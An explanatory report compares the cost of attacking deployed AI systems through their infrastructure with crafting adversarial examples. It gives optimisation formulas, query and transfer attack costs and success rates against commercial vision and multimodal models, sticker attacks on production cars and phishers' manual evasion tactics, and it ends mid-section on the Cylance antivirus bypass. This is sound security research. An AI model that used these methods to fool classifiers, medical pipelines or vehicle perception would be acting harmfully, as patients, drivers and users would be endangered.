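# Attacking AI systems through their infrastructure or through adversarial examples: cost and evidence

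## AI components, attack routes and the meaning of initial access

Attacks on AI systems are attempts to make a product that relies on a trained model fail, or to steal what the product holds, such as patient records or the model itself. Two research fields study them. Adversarial machine learning deals with attacks on the way a model turns data into outputs. Its best-known example is a photograph with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier name the wrong object. Ordinary computer security deals with stolen passwords, unpatched servers and tampered files. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, catalogues adversarial machine learning attacks and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to the older cybersecurity taxonomies. An attacker can use either kind of attack, and will presumably choose whichever costs less. Comparing their costs requires specifying what an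 AI system consists of and where the attacker starts.

### One scan's path through a hospital

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system at the University of Pennsylvania that looks for fatty liver in abdominal CT scans ordered for other reasons. A scanner sends its images to the hospital's central archive. Once a technologist marks the examination complete, the archive selects eligible examinations by their procedure code and forwards them to a rented server in Microsoft's cloud. Before the model runs, software there checks that the images were taken without contrast dye, are in the right orientation and have slices of a suitable, even thickness. The model then outlines the liver and spleen, and further code averages the brightness inside each outline in Hounsfield units, the standard scale for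 how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. A fixed rule classifies the liver as fatty if its average is below 40 units or more than 10 units below the spleen's. The system sends the numbers to the reporting software, where the radiologist can pull them into the patient's report. It also sends a copy of the images with the outlines drawn on back to the archive for the radiologist to check.

Much of what determines whether a scan on this path produces a usable result happens outside the model. In one 60-day period, 3,178 examinations looked eligible and 2,697 reached the server. The software rejected 1,706 of those on technical grounds, and the model analysed the other 991. Network faults then stopped about a fifth of the results from arriving, so roughly one eligible examination in four produced a finding that a radiologist could use. Cook, Klug and colleagues report in *State of the AI* (2026)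 that at Mayo Clinic, where 17 in-house algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, one model stopped receiving scans because of a changed text label on an image series, not an attack.

The visible path depends on parts that are out of view: the labelled scans used to train the model, the programming language and free libraries that the software installs, the virtual machine, and the accounts and keys that protect the links between them. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 assets in a typical production system, one of which is the trained model file. The model is the *AI component*, and the *AI system* is the model together with its data, preprocessing, software, servers and the rules applied to its output.

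### Three kinds of attack

An *evasion perturbation* is a constrained change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a model err. The changed input is an *adversarial example*. The attacker states the goal as a mathematical problem, such as finding the smallest change to an image's pixels that changes the model's answer, and uses a computer to search for a solution. Against the liver model, the attacker would search for faint changes that shift the outline onto the wrong tissue until the average brightness exceeds the threshold.

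In a *hand-made evasion*, the attacker alters an input by guesswork or expertise, without optimising it against a model. For example, someone who knew the Pennsylvania intake rules could export a scan with uneven slices, and the software would set it aside as unsuitable before it reached the model.

A *system-level attack* targets the data, software, credentials or machines around the model. In the sample report from Chatterjee and colleagues, the liver measures 30 units and the spleen 49, so the rule indicates fatty liver. An intruder in the archive who brightened every liver pixel by 10 units would raise the liver's figure to 40, and the rule would no longer indicate fatty liver, even though the model had outlined both organs correctly. An intruder on the server could do the same more simply by editing the rule. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026)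 describes two demonstrations of such attacks on hospital data. Dameff and colleagues read and altered hospital messages in transit in 2018, and Mirsky and colleagues added and removed signs of lung cancer in scan files in 2019.

One operation can combine a system-level attack with an evasion attack. For example, an attacker might break into the archive to plant an adversarial example, an image carrying an evasion perturbation. The break-in and the perturbation each have their own cost. The term "evasion" also has two meanings in the field. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) notes that machine learning papers use it for misclassification at the moment of use, while security staff use it for getting anything malicious past a detector, by any means.

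### Five levels of initial access

*Initial access* is what the attacker can already do when the cost comparison begins. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the term differently, for the stage at which an intruder first gets into a system. Research papers are often vague about what access the attacker starts with. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one in which the attacker has "no access to the target model" and, in the same sentence, access to it through a programming interface. Five levels of initial access cover most cases.

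The most limited form of access is *sending inputs*, which NIST calls query access. The attacker submits inputs and sees the outputs. This lets the attacker test hand-made evasions, search for a perturbation by trial and error, and extract some information about the model or its training data. Some services return a score for every possible answer. Others return only the final answer, which makes the search harder. A clinic that uploaded scans to the Pennsylvania archive might get nothing back, since the finding goes to the hospital's radiologist. Apruzzese and colleagues call systems of this kind invisible because ordinary users may not know whether anything happened, or why.

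*Controlling the scene or the camera feed* means deciding what the sensor records. Controlling the feed gives an attacker more power. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) observe in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that an attacker who can alter the raw pixels can replace the whole image, whereas one who controls only the scene must build a physical object, or project a picture, that still works once a camera has captured it. In the hospital, the patient on the table has a little control over the scene, but only someone with access to the scanner's software or cable can control the feed.

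An attacker with the third level, *writing to a data source*, can add or change records that the system will later trust. Hospitals exchange medical images through a standard called DICOM, which makes authentication optional. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026. After removing decoys and other false signals, they found 3,979 imaging services that accepted connections from strangers, all without encryption. If such a service also lacks authorisation checks, a stranger can add false records to it. Yaben and colleagues ran only a harmless connection test, so the number of services that would accept a forged scan is unknown.

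An attacker who writes to a live archive changes the model's inputs, while one who writes to the training data changes the model itself, which is called *poisoning*. Being able to do one does not necessarily mean being able to do the other, because the live archive may have no link to the scans used to train the model. Bitton and colleagues polled eight security and machine learning experts, who rated access to training data as hard to obtain and access to sensor data as easy.

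*Holding a valid credential* means having a password, key or token that the system accepts. The access it gives depends on the account. A radiologist's login would let an attacker read studies and edit reports, while a cloud administrator's might let them copy the server's entire disk, including the model. MITRE notes that intruders with valid credentials are harder to detect and can create more accounts.

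At the fifth level, the attacker is *running code on the host*, the machine that holds the model. Depending on the permissions of the compromised program, the attacker can read the model file, edit the threshold, change results before they are sent, and collect other credentials from memory or disk. Most reported incidents in healthcare stem from flaws in exposed web applications and from careless remote access, according to *DICOMHawk* (2026), a study of decoy imaging servers.

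The levels of access are not strictly ordered. Running code on the server does not give an attacker physical access to the scanner, and a junior clerk's password may be less useful than an unsecured archive. A comparison of two attacks must therefore start both from the same level or include the cost of getting from one level to another.

### Why white-box knowledge costs extra

The classic methods for finding perturbations need white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's parameters, which lets an attacker calculate how each pixel affects the output. Sending inputs, controlling a scene or writing to an archive does not provide this access. A private model's parameters are stored in a file on a server, and Bitton and colleagues' experts ranked access to that file as the hardest capability to obtain. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026),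 which covers models that detect network intrusions, assumes that a real attacker does not have this access.

So a white-box attack on a private model often requires a break-in, and any estimate of the attack's effort and expense should include it. After the break-in, the attacker may not need a perturbation, because somebody who can read the model file on the hospital's server can quite possibly edit the rule beside it. A perturbation still makes sense if the hospital would notice tampering on the server, if the intruder could only read and not write, or if the same model also runs somewhere better guarded. An attacker may also copy the model to craft and test inputs against it offline, where defenders can hardly see the work, as MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* describes.

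There are exceptions. Some developers publish their models, and others ship them inside phone apps. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 41% of apps with machine learning did nothing to protect the model. An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, compute the perturbation there and hope that the perturbation also works on the target. The experts polled by Bitton and colleagues thought such data was easy to obtain. But even a perfect copy of the model doesn't give an attacker everything the attack needs. Someone with the liver model's parameters, for example, must also know how the software selects scans.

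### Cost and the work factor

An attack takes labour, expertise, queries, computing and money, and the attacker risks being caught. Researchers tend to report whichever of these a computer can count. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 27% did not mention economics, and that those that measured cost often left out human effort.

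The number of queries can be a misleading measure of the effort behind an attack. In a contest to disguise phishing pages from machine learning detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries, but those took two people 42 days and a great deal of knowledge about web pages. The third-placed entrant used 608 queries and finished alone in 12 days. The winners spent part of their time waiting to see how rivals fared, so the 42 days overstate their labour, but their attack probably still took more work.

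Security engineers express the total as a *work factor*, the effort and resources an attacker needs to succeed. IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* ties the estimate to an adversary "with specified expertise and resources", because the same attack can be much easier for a better-equipped attacker. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 passwords of four lower-case letters. A person typing one a second would need a little over five days to try them all, while a machine testing a million a second would need about half a second. Designers who reason this way try to make an attack take more effort and resources than the attacker's gain would justify, since they do not expect to make it impossible.

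The effort an attack takes is easy to estimate for passwords, and an experimenter can still estimate it for a perturbation search by counting queries and computing hours. It is much harder to estimate for a break-in, because finding a flaw in a server may take an afternoon or a year, and once somebody publishes the flaw, the next attacker needs almost no effort to find it.

### The claim that ordinary software is the likelier route

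The claim that attackers will mostly exploit the computers that run machine learning systems goes back to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, on the blog Schneier on Security. Schneier expected machine learning to follow cryptography, where academics break ciphers but attackers in practice mostly exploit the computers that run them. Researchers had made a 3D-printed turtle that a model classified as a gun, and had put stickers on a stop sign so that a model classified it as a speed limit sign. Schneier wrote that it would be "far easier" for someone who had hacked into the system to swap the labels "gun" and "turtle".

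Attacking the infrastructure is far easier for someone already running code on the host, but it is not an option for someone who can only put stickers on a stop sign. Schneier conceded part of this, noting that attacking through inputs uses the system as its makers intended, which is much safer for the attacker than hacking a network, and that it may scale better than breaking into computers one at a time.

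The same year, Evtimov and colleagues examined a deployed product with full access and similarly judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues added evidence from industry in 2022, most of which concerns hand-made evasion, such as phishing pages with blurred or cropped logos. This is good evidence that attackers seldom compute perturbations, but it does not support the claim that they break into servers instead.

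The opposing view is that defenders should assume the worst case. A defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works (Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography), and nobody can rule out a more capable attacker next year. NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for white-box analysis. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests defences for language models, goes further and gives its attackers ample computing power, because the aim is to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this as research, but they object to using it as a guide for a company with a limited budget that must decide what to fix first.

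## What it takes to craft an evasion perturbation

To craft an evasion perturbation, an attacker must find small changes to an input that push the model towards a mistake. Without the model's parameters, the attacker must estimate these changes from the model's outputs or from a different model. The changed input must also remain effective after any alteration on its way to the target model.

### The optimisation problem

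A model's *loss* is a number that measures how far its output is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. For an input x with correct answer y, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, state the problem in essentially this form:

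maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

L is the loss, δ is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the most that any input value may change. In a colour photograph, the values are the red, green and blue levels of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Common choices for ε are 0.05 and 16/255 (about 0.06). The limit is a proxy for keeping the change unnoticeable to people, but real attackers need not respect it, as Evtimov and colleagues point out. An attack is *untargeted* if any wrong answer will do and *targeted* if the attacker wants a particular one, which is harder to achieve.

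Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast approximate solution. It uses the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each input value, how quickly the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker adds ε to every value with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A small linear model shows how slight changes to an input can flip its classification. The model multiplies three inputs by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds a bias of −1, and assigns the input to class A if the score is above zero and class B if it is below. For the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), the score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, so the answer is A. An attacker who may change each value by 0.05 lowers the first and third, which have positive weights, and raises the second, giving (0.35, 0.55, 0.25). This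 lowers the score by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, to −0.1, so the answer becomes B. Of the eight ways to move all three values by exactly 0.05, only this one takes the score below zero.

The shift in the score equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so it grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the weights were equally large, choosing the correct sign for every change would move the score about 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528) as choosing signs at random typically would. This is why random noise of the same strength seldom disturbs a classifier, and why knowing the correct signs helps an attacker so much.

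Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the input changes. Attackers therefore usually take many small signed steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping every value within ε of the original. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per step. Even a single large step can be enough. One network that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested misclassified 89.4% of the images they had altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

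### Estimating the gradient from a model's answers

An attacker who can only send inputs cannot compute the model's gradient directly, but can estimate it one input value at a time. They raise the value slightly and query the model, lower it slightly and query again, then divide the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two inputs. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for a single step on a 224 by 224 colour image. *ZOO* (2017), which builds an attack on this estimate, puts the figure at 536,406 for a 299 by 299 image and notes that a targeted attack can need hundreds of steps. Commercial face recognition costs $0.001 or more per call, according to *From Head to Tail* (2025). At $0.001 per call, one step on the smaller image would cost about $300 and a hundred steps about $30,000.

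In practice, attacks don't work this way, because a rough estimate of the gradient is enough. The attack in *ZOO* updates only a few values at a time, starting with those likely to matter most. The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) changes the whole image at once. It queries the model with a random noise pattern added to the image, then with the same pattern subtracted, and weights the pattern by the difference in score. The sum of many weighted patterns points roughly along the gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that recovering the signs of the largest 20–30% of the gradient's entries is enough for attacks to succeed more than 70% of the time.

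In 2018, the number of queries an attack needed depended heavily on how much the service revealed. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a standard image classifier with ε at 0.05. When the model returned a score for every class, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% succeeded. With only the top class and its score, the median rose to 49,624. With only the top label, it reached 2.7 million, and 90% still succeeded. At the $2.40 per thousand queries they quote for one commercial service, the medians would cost about $28, $119 and $6,480. Labels are much less useful than scores because a tiny change to an image almost never alters the label, and the attacker learns nothing from two identical answers. The researchers worked around this by adding noise to many copies of the image and counting how often the desired label appeared, which gave them an approximate score.

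Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries than targeted ones. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports that the Square attack, an established method, had a 99.8% success rate against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with an average of 401 queries.

Liu and colleagues have since made the label-only attack work with few queries too. Their attack moves every value in the image by the same amount, up or down, so it only has to find the pattern of signs. It derives its first pattern from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image, without any queries. It then reverses the signs of whole blocks of values, keeps a reversal if the model still misclassifies the image under a smaller change, and moves on to finer blocks. On ResNet-50, with ε at 0.05, the attack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, 92% within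 500 and 97.5% within 1,000. Models trained on adversarial examples were harder to fool. Against one such ImageNet model, about half the attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries.

They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. With the same ε, the attack succeeded on 100% of images at Imagga and Google, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent, and the successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. These success rates are higher than the same attack achieved in its first 50 queries against ResNet-50 in the laboratory. Part of the reason may be that the measure is lenient. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the top label changes, and a general labelling service has many overlapping labels, so some of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable descriptions of the picture. An attacker who wants to get a banned image past a filter needs a more specific error.

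Targeted attacks on label-only services still take more queries, usually 10,000 to 50,000 according to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025). The paper also reports that starting from a perturbation computed on a different model cut the average for one existing attack from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and that half of the images needed no more than 12.

### Borrowing the gradient from another model

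That head start relies on *transfer*, the tendency of a perturbation that fools one model to fool others. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker crafts the perturbation using only a substitute model and never queries the target before the attack.

Five years ago, attacking a model through a substitute looked unreliable. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) objected that most experiments had let the attacker train the substitute on exactly the same data as the target. They trained pairs of classifiers with the same architecture, varied how many classes and how much data the two shared, and did not let the attacker see the target's outputs. The attack's success, measured as the fall in the target's accuracy, had no simple relationship with the overlap. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the fall was 35% when the models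 shared half the classes and three-quarters of the data, more than for any neighbouring combination. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, attacks were less successful when the models shared more data. When the models had few classes in common, results on the larger datasets also varied widely from run to run.

Training one of the mid-sized classifiers took only 1.25 hours on a single graphics processor. The difficulty was that an attacker with one attempt could not tell beforehand whether it would work. Richards and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by hiding a random selection of classes from the substitute model at each step, so that the perturbation could not depend on any one class.

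*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) summarised these results as a success rate of 33% or lower for "grey-box" attackers, who have only partial knowledge of the target, and 100% for white-box attackers. It concluded that few such attacks would be viable in practice. The 33% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes substitute models that researchers trained from scratch on half of a modest dataset. An attacker today can download several large image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and optimise a perturbation against all of them together.

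Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, crafted evasion perturbations against multimodal models, which accept images along with text and reply in text. The attacker picks a source photograph and a target photograph, say a panda and a dog. The attacker then runs an openly available multimodal model on their own machine and has it describe the panda photograph repeatedly with different parts covered, to find which parts most affect the description. Finally, the attacker optimises the perturbation for 300 steps against eight public encoders, so that the numbers they output for the panda resemble those for the dog, and concentrates the changes in the parts that most affect the description.

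The test used 100 pairs of photographs with ε at 16/255. The attack sent no queries to the target while crafting the images, and it succeeded on 93% of pairs against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each image took 6.35 minutes of optimisation, or 3.28 minutes with an early-stopping rule that lowered success by one percentage point. When the attacker sent the covered pictures to the target instead of the local model, success rose to 97%, 85% and 70%. That version needed 121 queries per image, which cost $0.15 for GPT-5 and $0.21 for each of the others.

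These percentages depend heavily on the threshold for success, which was a similarity of 0.3 between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture. Human judges agreed with the automatic verdict in 93.7% of 300 cases, so the threshold isn't arbitrary, but it is generous. Under a stricter test, in which the description had to match all three keywords assigned to the target picture, the no-query attack succeeded only 19%, 16% and 10% of the time. The attack usually moves the description closer to the target but seldom reproduces the whole scene.

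The other choice is the size of the change. Halving ε to 8/255 reduced the stronger version's success rate from 97% to 82% on GPT-5, from 85% to 46% on Gemini, and from 70% to 5% on Claude. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%. This attack would be much less dependable if the change had to be really hard to see.

Success also depends on the target model. Two earlier transfer attacks succeeded 96% and 92% of the time against GPT-5, but only 9% and 20% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker choosing a method in advance would not have known about this difference. The no-query attack also worked against models that reason at length before answering, succeeding 81% of the time against OpenAI's o3 and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in extended-thinking mode.

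Attacking models that read only text requires a different kind of search. A word can't change by 0.05 as a pixel can, so the attacker has to try whole substitutions, and the signed step gives at best a hint about which to try. The attacks on language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* had ample computing power, so they are weak evidence of how much a single successful input requires.

### What deployed services add back

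In a laboratory, an experimenter can query a classifier without limit and control the exact pixels it receives. Commercial services limit queries and alter the images sent to them, and some systems return no output.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the rate limits of three face-recognition services. Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. Amazon Rekognition allows 25 to 100 a second for most image requests, and Face++ starts at about 3 a second. Rate limits were a serious obstacle to the older attack methods but barely affect the newest untargeted ones. At 10 requests a second, the naive gradient estimate would take more than eight hours per step, and the median label-only attack of 2018 would take just over three days. An attack of 20 queries would take two seconds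 at that rate, or a minute on Azure's free tier.

A provider can also watch for runs of nearly identical images, which a search for a perturbation produces. A defence called Blacklight blocks senders who submit such runs, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it caught the rival label-only attacks between 95% and 100% of the time. It caught none of their own attacks once they added random noise to each query. Evtimov and colleagues had recommended this kind of lockout after finding that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model. The recommendation still seems sound, but attackers can evidently get around a lockout that relies on similarity between images.

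Preprocessing is the second complication. A service may resize, compress or crop an image before the model receives it, and a perturbation made for the original pixels may not survive. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy put 50 altered images through common operations and sent them to GPT-5. The attack's success rate was 94% without processing, between 90% and 96% after JPEG compression, and between 94% and 96% after resizing. These routine operations therefore gave almost no protection, at least at this ε. Smoothing lowered the success rate further, to 64% with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and to 56% when each pixel became the average of its neighbours.

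They also uploaded 100 finished images by hand through the ordinary web pages of the three commercial models, without knowing what preprocessing took place, and 92% succeeded. The same method averaged 79% across the three models in the main test, but here they had selected the images and may have favoured ones already known to work. A smaller test in *DP-TRAE* (2025) combined a transferred starting point with a limited number of queries against Baidu's image-recognition service, and succeeded on 92% of 50 images. Many of those were misclassified before the attacker had used up the queries, which again suggests that transfer accounted for most of the success.

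Query attacks are impossible when a system returns nothing to the sender. The clinic that uploads scans to the Pennsylvania hospital's archive faces this limit. So do the patients in an example from Richards and colleagues, in which the patients want to deceive a hospital's model for judging pain from facial expressions. Transfer is then the only option that does not require a break-in. It is less promising than the commercial figures suggest, because the high success rates come from general photographs, for which excellent public substitute models exist. The conditions for attacking a liver model trained on one hospital's scans may be closer to those of 2021.

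### Perturbations on physical objects

A perturbation on a physical object has to work from many angles and distances, in changing light, and in the colours a printer can reproduce, so a pattern that succeeds in one photograph may fail in the next.

The usual solution is to optimise for the average case:

maximise the average of L(t(x + δ), y) over many random transformations t

Each t is a simulated view of the object, perhaps rotated, shrunk, darkened or blurred. At every step the attacker generates a batch of these views and follows the average of their gradients. With 30 views per step, this takes 30 times as much computation as the digital attack. The attacker also restricts the pattern to colours that a printer can produce. Because a sticker has to be visible to the camera, attackers often limit its area instead of how much each pixel may change. The remaining manual work is to print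 the pattern, mount it, drive past it, and start again if it fails.

A car's camera also records video, so fooling the model in one frame is rarely enough. Evtimov and colleagues observed that the effect of physical adversarial examples comes and goes from frame to frame, and they suggested treating this inconsistency as a sign of attack. If a sticker hides a sign from the model in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding it in ten consecutive frames is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making a false sign appear is easier if a single detection is enough. A pattern that works in only 10% of frames would produce at least one detection in ten frames about 65% of the time.

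### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Without access to the car's model, the researchers optimised altered speed-limit signs under random transformations and then printed them. The signs consistently fooled the car in real driving, but a test on one product cannot establish how widely such attacks would work.

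The best evidence on that point comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, written for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They borrowed or rented four recent-model cars from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They chose the three published attacks that had hidden signs from unfamiliar models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three from the papers and consulted the original authors. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, in the original laboratory conditions.

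The team computed stickers to fool two public object detectors, put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and drove towards the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright afternoon sun. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs (one recognised both), which gave five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times. The team counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

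Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but worked on none of the four cars in this test.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. In such a car, a single correct detection during the approach defeats a hiding attack. When the team recalculated published results to account for this, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box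 access.

Memory cannot explain the whole pattern, however. All six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car without it, while the car that two attacks fooled did have it. The sticker's failure to transfer to an unknown detector is probably at least as important. The test speed may also have weakened the attacks. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, so the camera has many more chances to detect the sign than at normal speed, and the same stickers might do somewhat better on a real road. On the other hand, the good light and unobstructed view may have helped the stickers work.

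An attacker could still exploit the two successes by targeting the one vulnerable model. Anyone who can rent that car can try a few stickers on it in private, find one that works every time and use only that one. The low overall success rate protects drivers from an attacker who puts up one sticker and hopes to affect every passing car, but it protects owners of the vulnerable model much less.

### Access, effort and success compared

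The success rates below come from different tasks and use different definitions of success, so they are useful for judging rough scale but not for ranking the methods. The effort column excludes the expertise and time spent developing each method.

| Attack | Access needed | Effort per input | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's parameters | One forward and one backward pass per step | 89.4% with a single step on one network (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy); 100% in the comparison by Raff and colleagues |
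| Query, with scores | Sending inputs and seeing a score for each class | Median of 11,550 queries for a chosen wrong answer | 99.2% on a laboratory classifier (Ilyas and colleagues) |
| Query, labels only | Sending inputs and seeing the top label | About 20 queries for any wrong answer | 75–100% on four commercial services (Liu and colleagues) |
| Transfer | Public substitute models and one chance to send the input | 3 to 6 minutes of optimisation, no queries | 63–93% on three commercial multimodal models, by a lenient measure (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) |
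| Transfer with queries | The same, plus the target's text replies | 121 queries, $0.15–0.21 | 70–97% on the same three models (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) |
| Physical, by transfer | Control of the scene and public substitute models | Optimisation over many simulated views, printing and road trials | 2 of 30 combinations on four production cars (Wang and colleagues) |

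## How attackers evade classifiers without computing perturbations

Attackers mostly seem to alter scam pages, malicious programs and spam posts by hand to get them past classifiers. Some of the best evidence comes from phishing. Criminals copy well-known login pages to steal passwords, and security companies use image classifiers to spot the copies.

### What phishers do to their pages

Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector's records for July 2022. The detector combines several image classifiers, including one that matches logos to companies and one that looks for login forms, and gives each page a phishing score. Pages with an inconclusive score go to a human analyst. For the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, the detector gave 9,174 pages an inconclusive score, out of hundreds of thousands it had analysed.

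Two of the researchers went through screenshots of the uncertain pages, asked of each whether it could be an adversarial example, and stopped at 100 candidates. By then they had looked at about 4,600 pages. The rest had confused the detector for more ordinary reasons, such as a logo that was missing from its training data, so only about 2% of the uncertain pages looked like possible evasion at all. The 100 candidates used these tactics:

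| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or tiled forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because one page can use several tactics. For example, six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking stop text-recognition software from reading the company's name, but a hurried person may still think the page is genuine. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades.

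The researchers could not prove how any given page was made. An optimiser could in principle produce a blurred logo, and only the attacker would know. They inferred that the work was done by hand because these tactics take little effort and are effective. That inference is reasonable, but the study has two weaknesses. The reviewers judged pages by eye, so they could have missed faint perturbations, which are designed to go unnoticed. The sample also excluded pages that the detector had confidently passed as safe, which would include those with the most successful perturbations. The study is therefore better evidence that hand-made evasion is common than that computed perturbations are absent.

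Phishers had no quick way to see this detector's verdict, which is another reason to doubt that they were running query attacks on it. They would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the phishing page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist, so a search that needs hundreds of verdicts would be very slow.

### The 2021 phishing contest

A public contest the year before gave attackers much better conditions. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes the rules and was written by CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detectors. Contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and could submit altered versions to seven detectors, each of which returned a probability that the page was phishing. The detectors read the page's code, not its image, and contestants could change the code in any way that left the page looking exactly the same on screen.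 For each page, they earned a point for every detector whose probability they brought below 0.1, up to a maximum of 70 points. Ties went to whoever had used fewer queries.

Four of the nine entrants scored 70, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Testing all ten pages on all seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners' 320 queries equaled fewer than five complete attempts.

The winners were two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky. By their account, they first considered querying the detectors many times, training substitute models on the results and attacking those offline. They dropped this plan because the leader already had a perfect score with 343 queries. Instead, they submitted some harmless pages to see how the detectors scored them, and came to suspect that the detectors were reacting to an unusual mix of characters. So they encoded the phishing page and scattered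 the pieces through a passage from the Bible, which required no gradients. Ryan Reeves, who competed alone and came third, didn't use gradients either. He tried popular websites from a list until he found one that all seven detectors accepted, Adobe's home page, and used it as cover for the phishing page.

### Why query counts mislead

The winners used about half as many queries as Reeves but took seven times as many person-days, 84 (two people for 42 days) compared with 12. Apruzzese and colleagues give the difference as eightfold.

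But nobody logged hours, so the elapsed days don't measure labour. The winners made their first recorded submission on day 31. The 343-query score that they say changed their plans appeared on day 41, and seven hours later they submitted nine pages that fooled every detector. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the pair started only on day 41, and the submission on day 31 supports them. Even so, the pair may have done much of the decisive work in a few days, in which case the gap in labour was far smaller than sevenfold.

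The number of queries was a poor guide to both effort and success. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, but it probably automated them and spent little human effort on them. At $0.001 each, the low end of the price for commercial face recognition, the queries would have cost about $10, much less than a day of a specialist's time. The entrant who finished last made 110,222 queries and scored three points.

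Query counts matter when each query is expensive or might expose the attacker. The contest's tie-break rule rewarded using fewer queries, so the winners relied on reasoning to reduce the number they needed. A criminal with no reason to save queries might well choose the fourth team's method. The contest also helped attackers by returning an exact probability for every query, which real detectors often do not do.

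### Cylance and the text from a game

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how security researchers defeated Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a file was malicious. The vendor shipped the model inside the product, so the researchers could take it apart on their own computer without breaking into anyone's systems. Detailed logs showed them each file's score, which ranged from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless).

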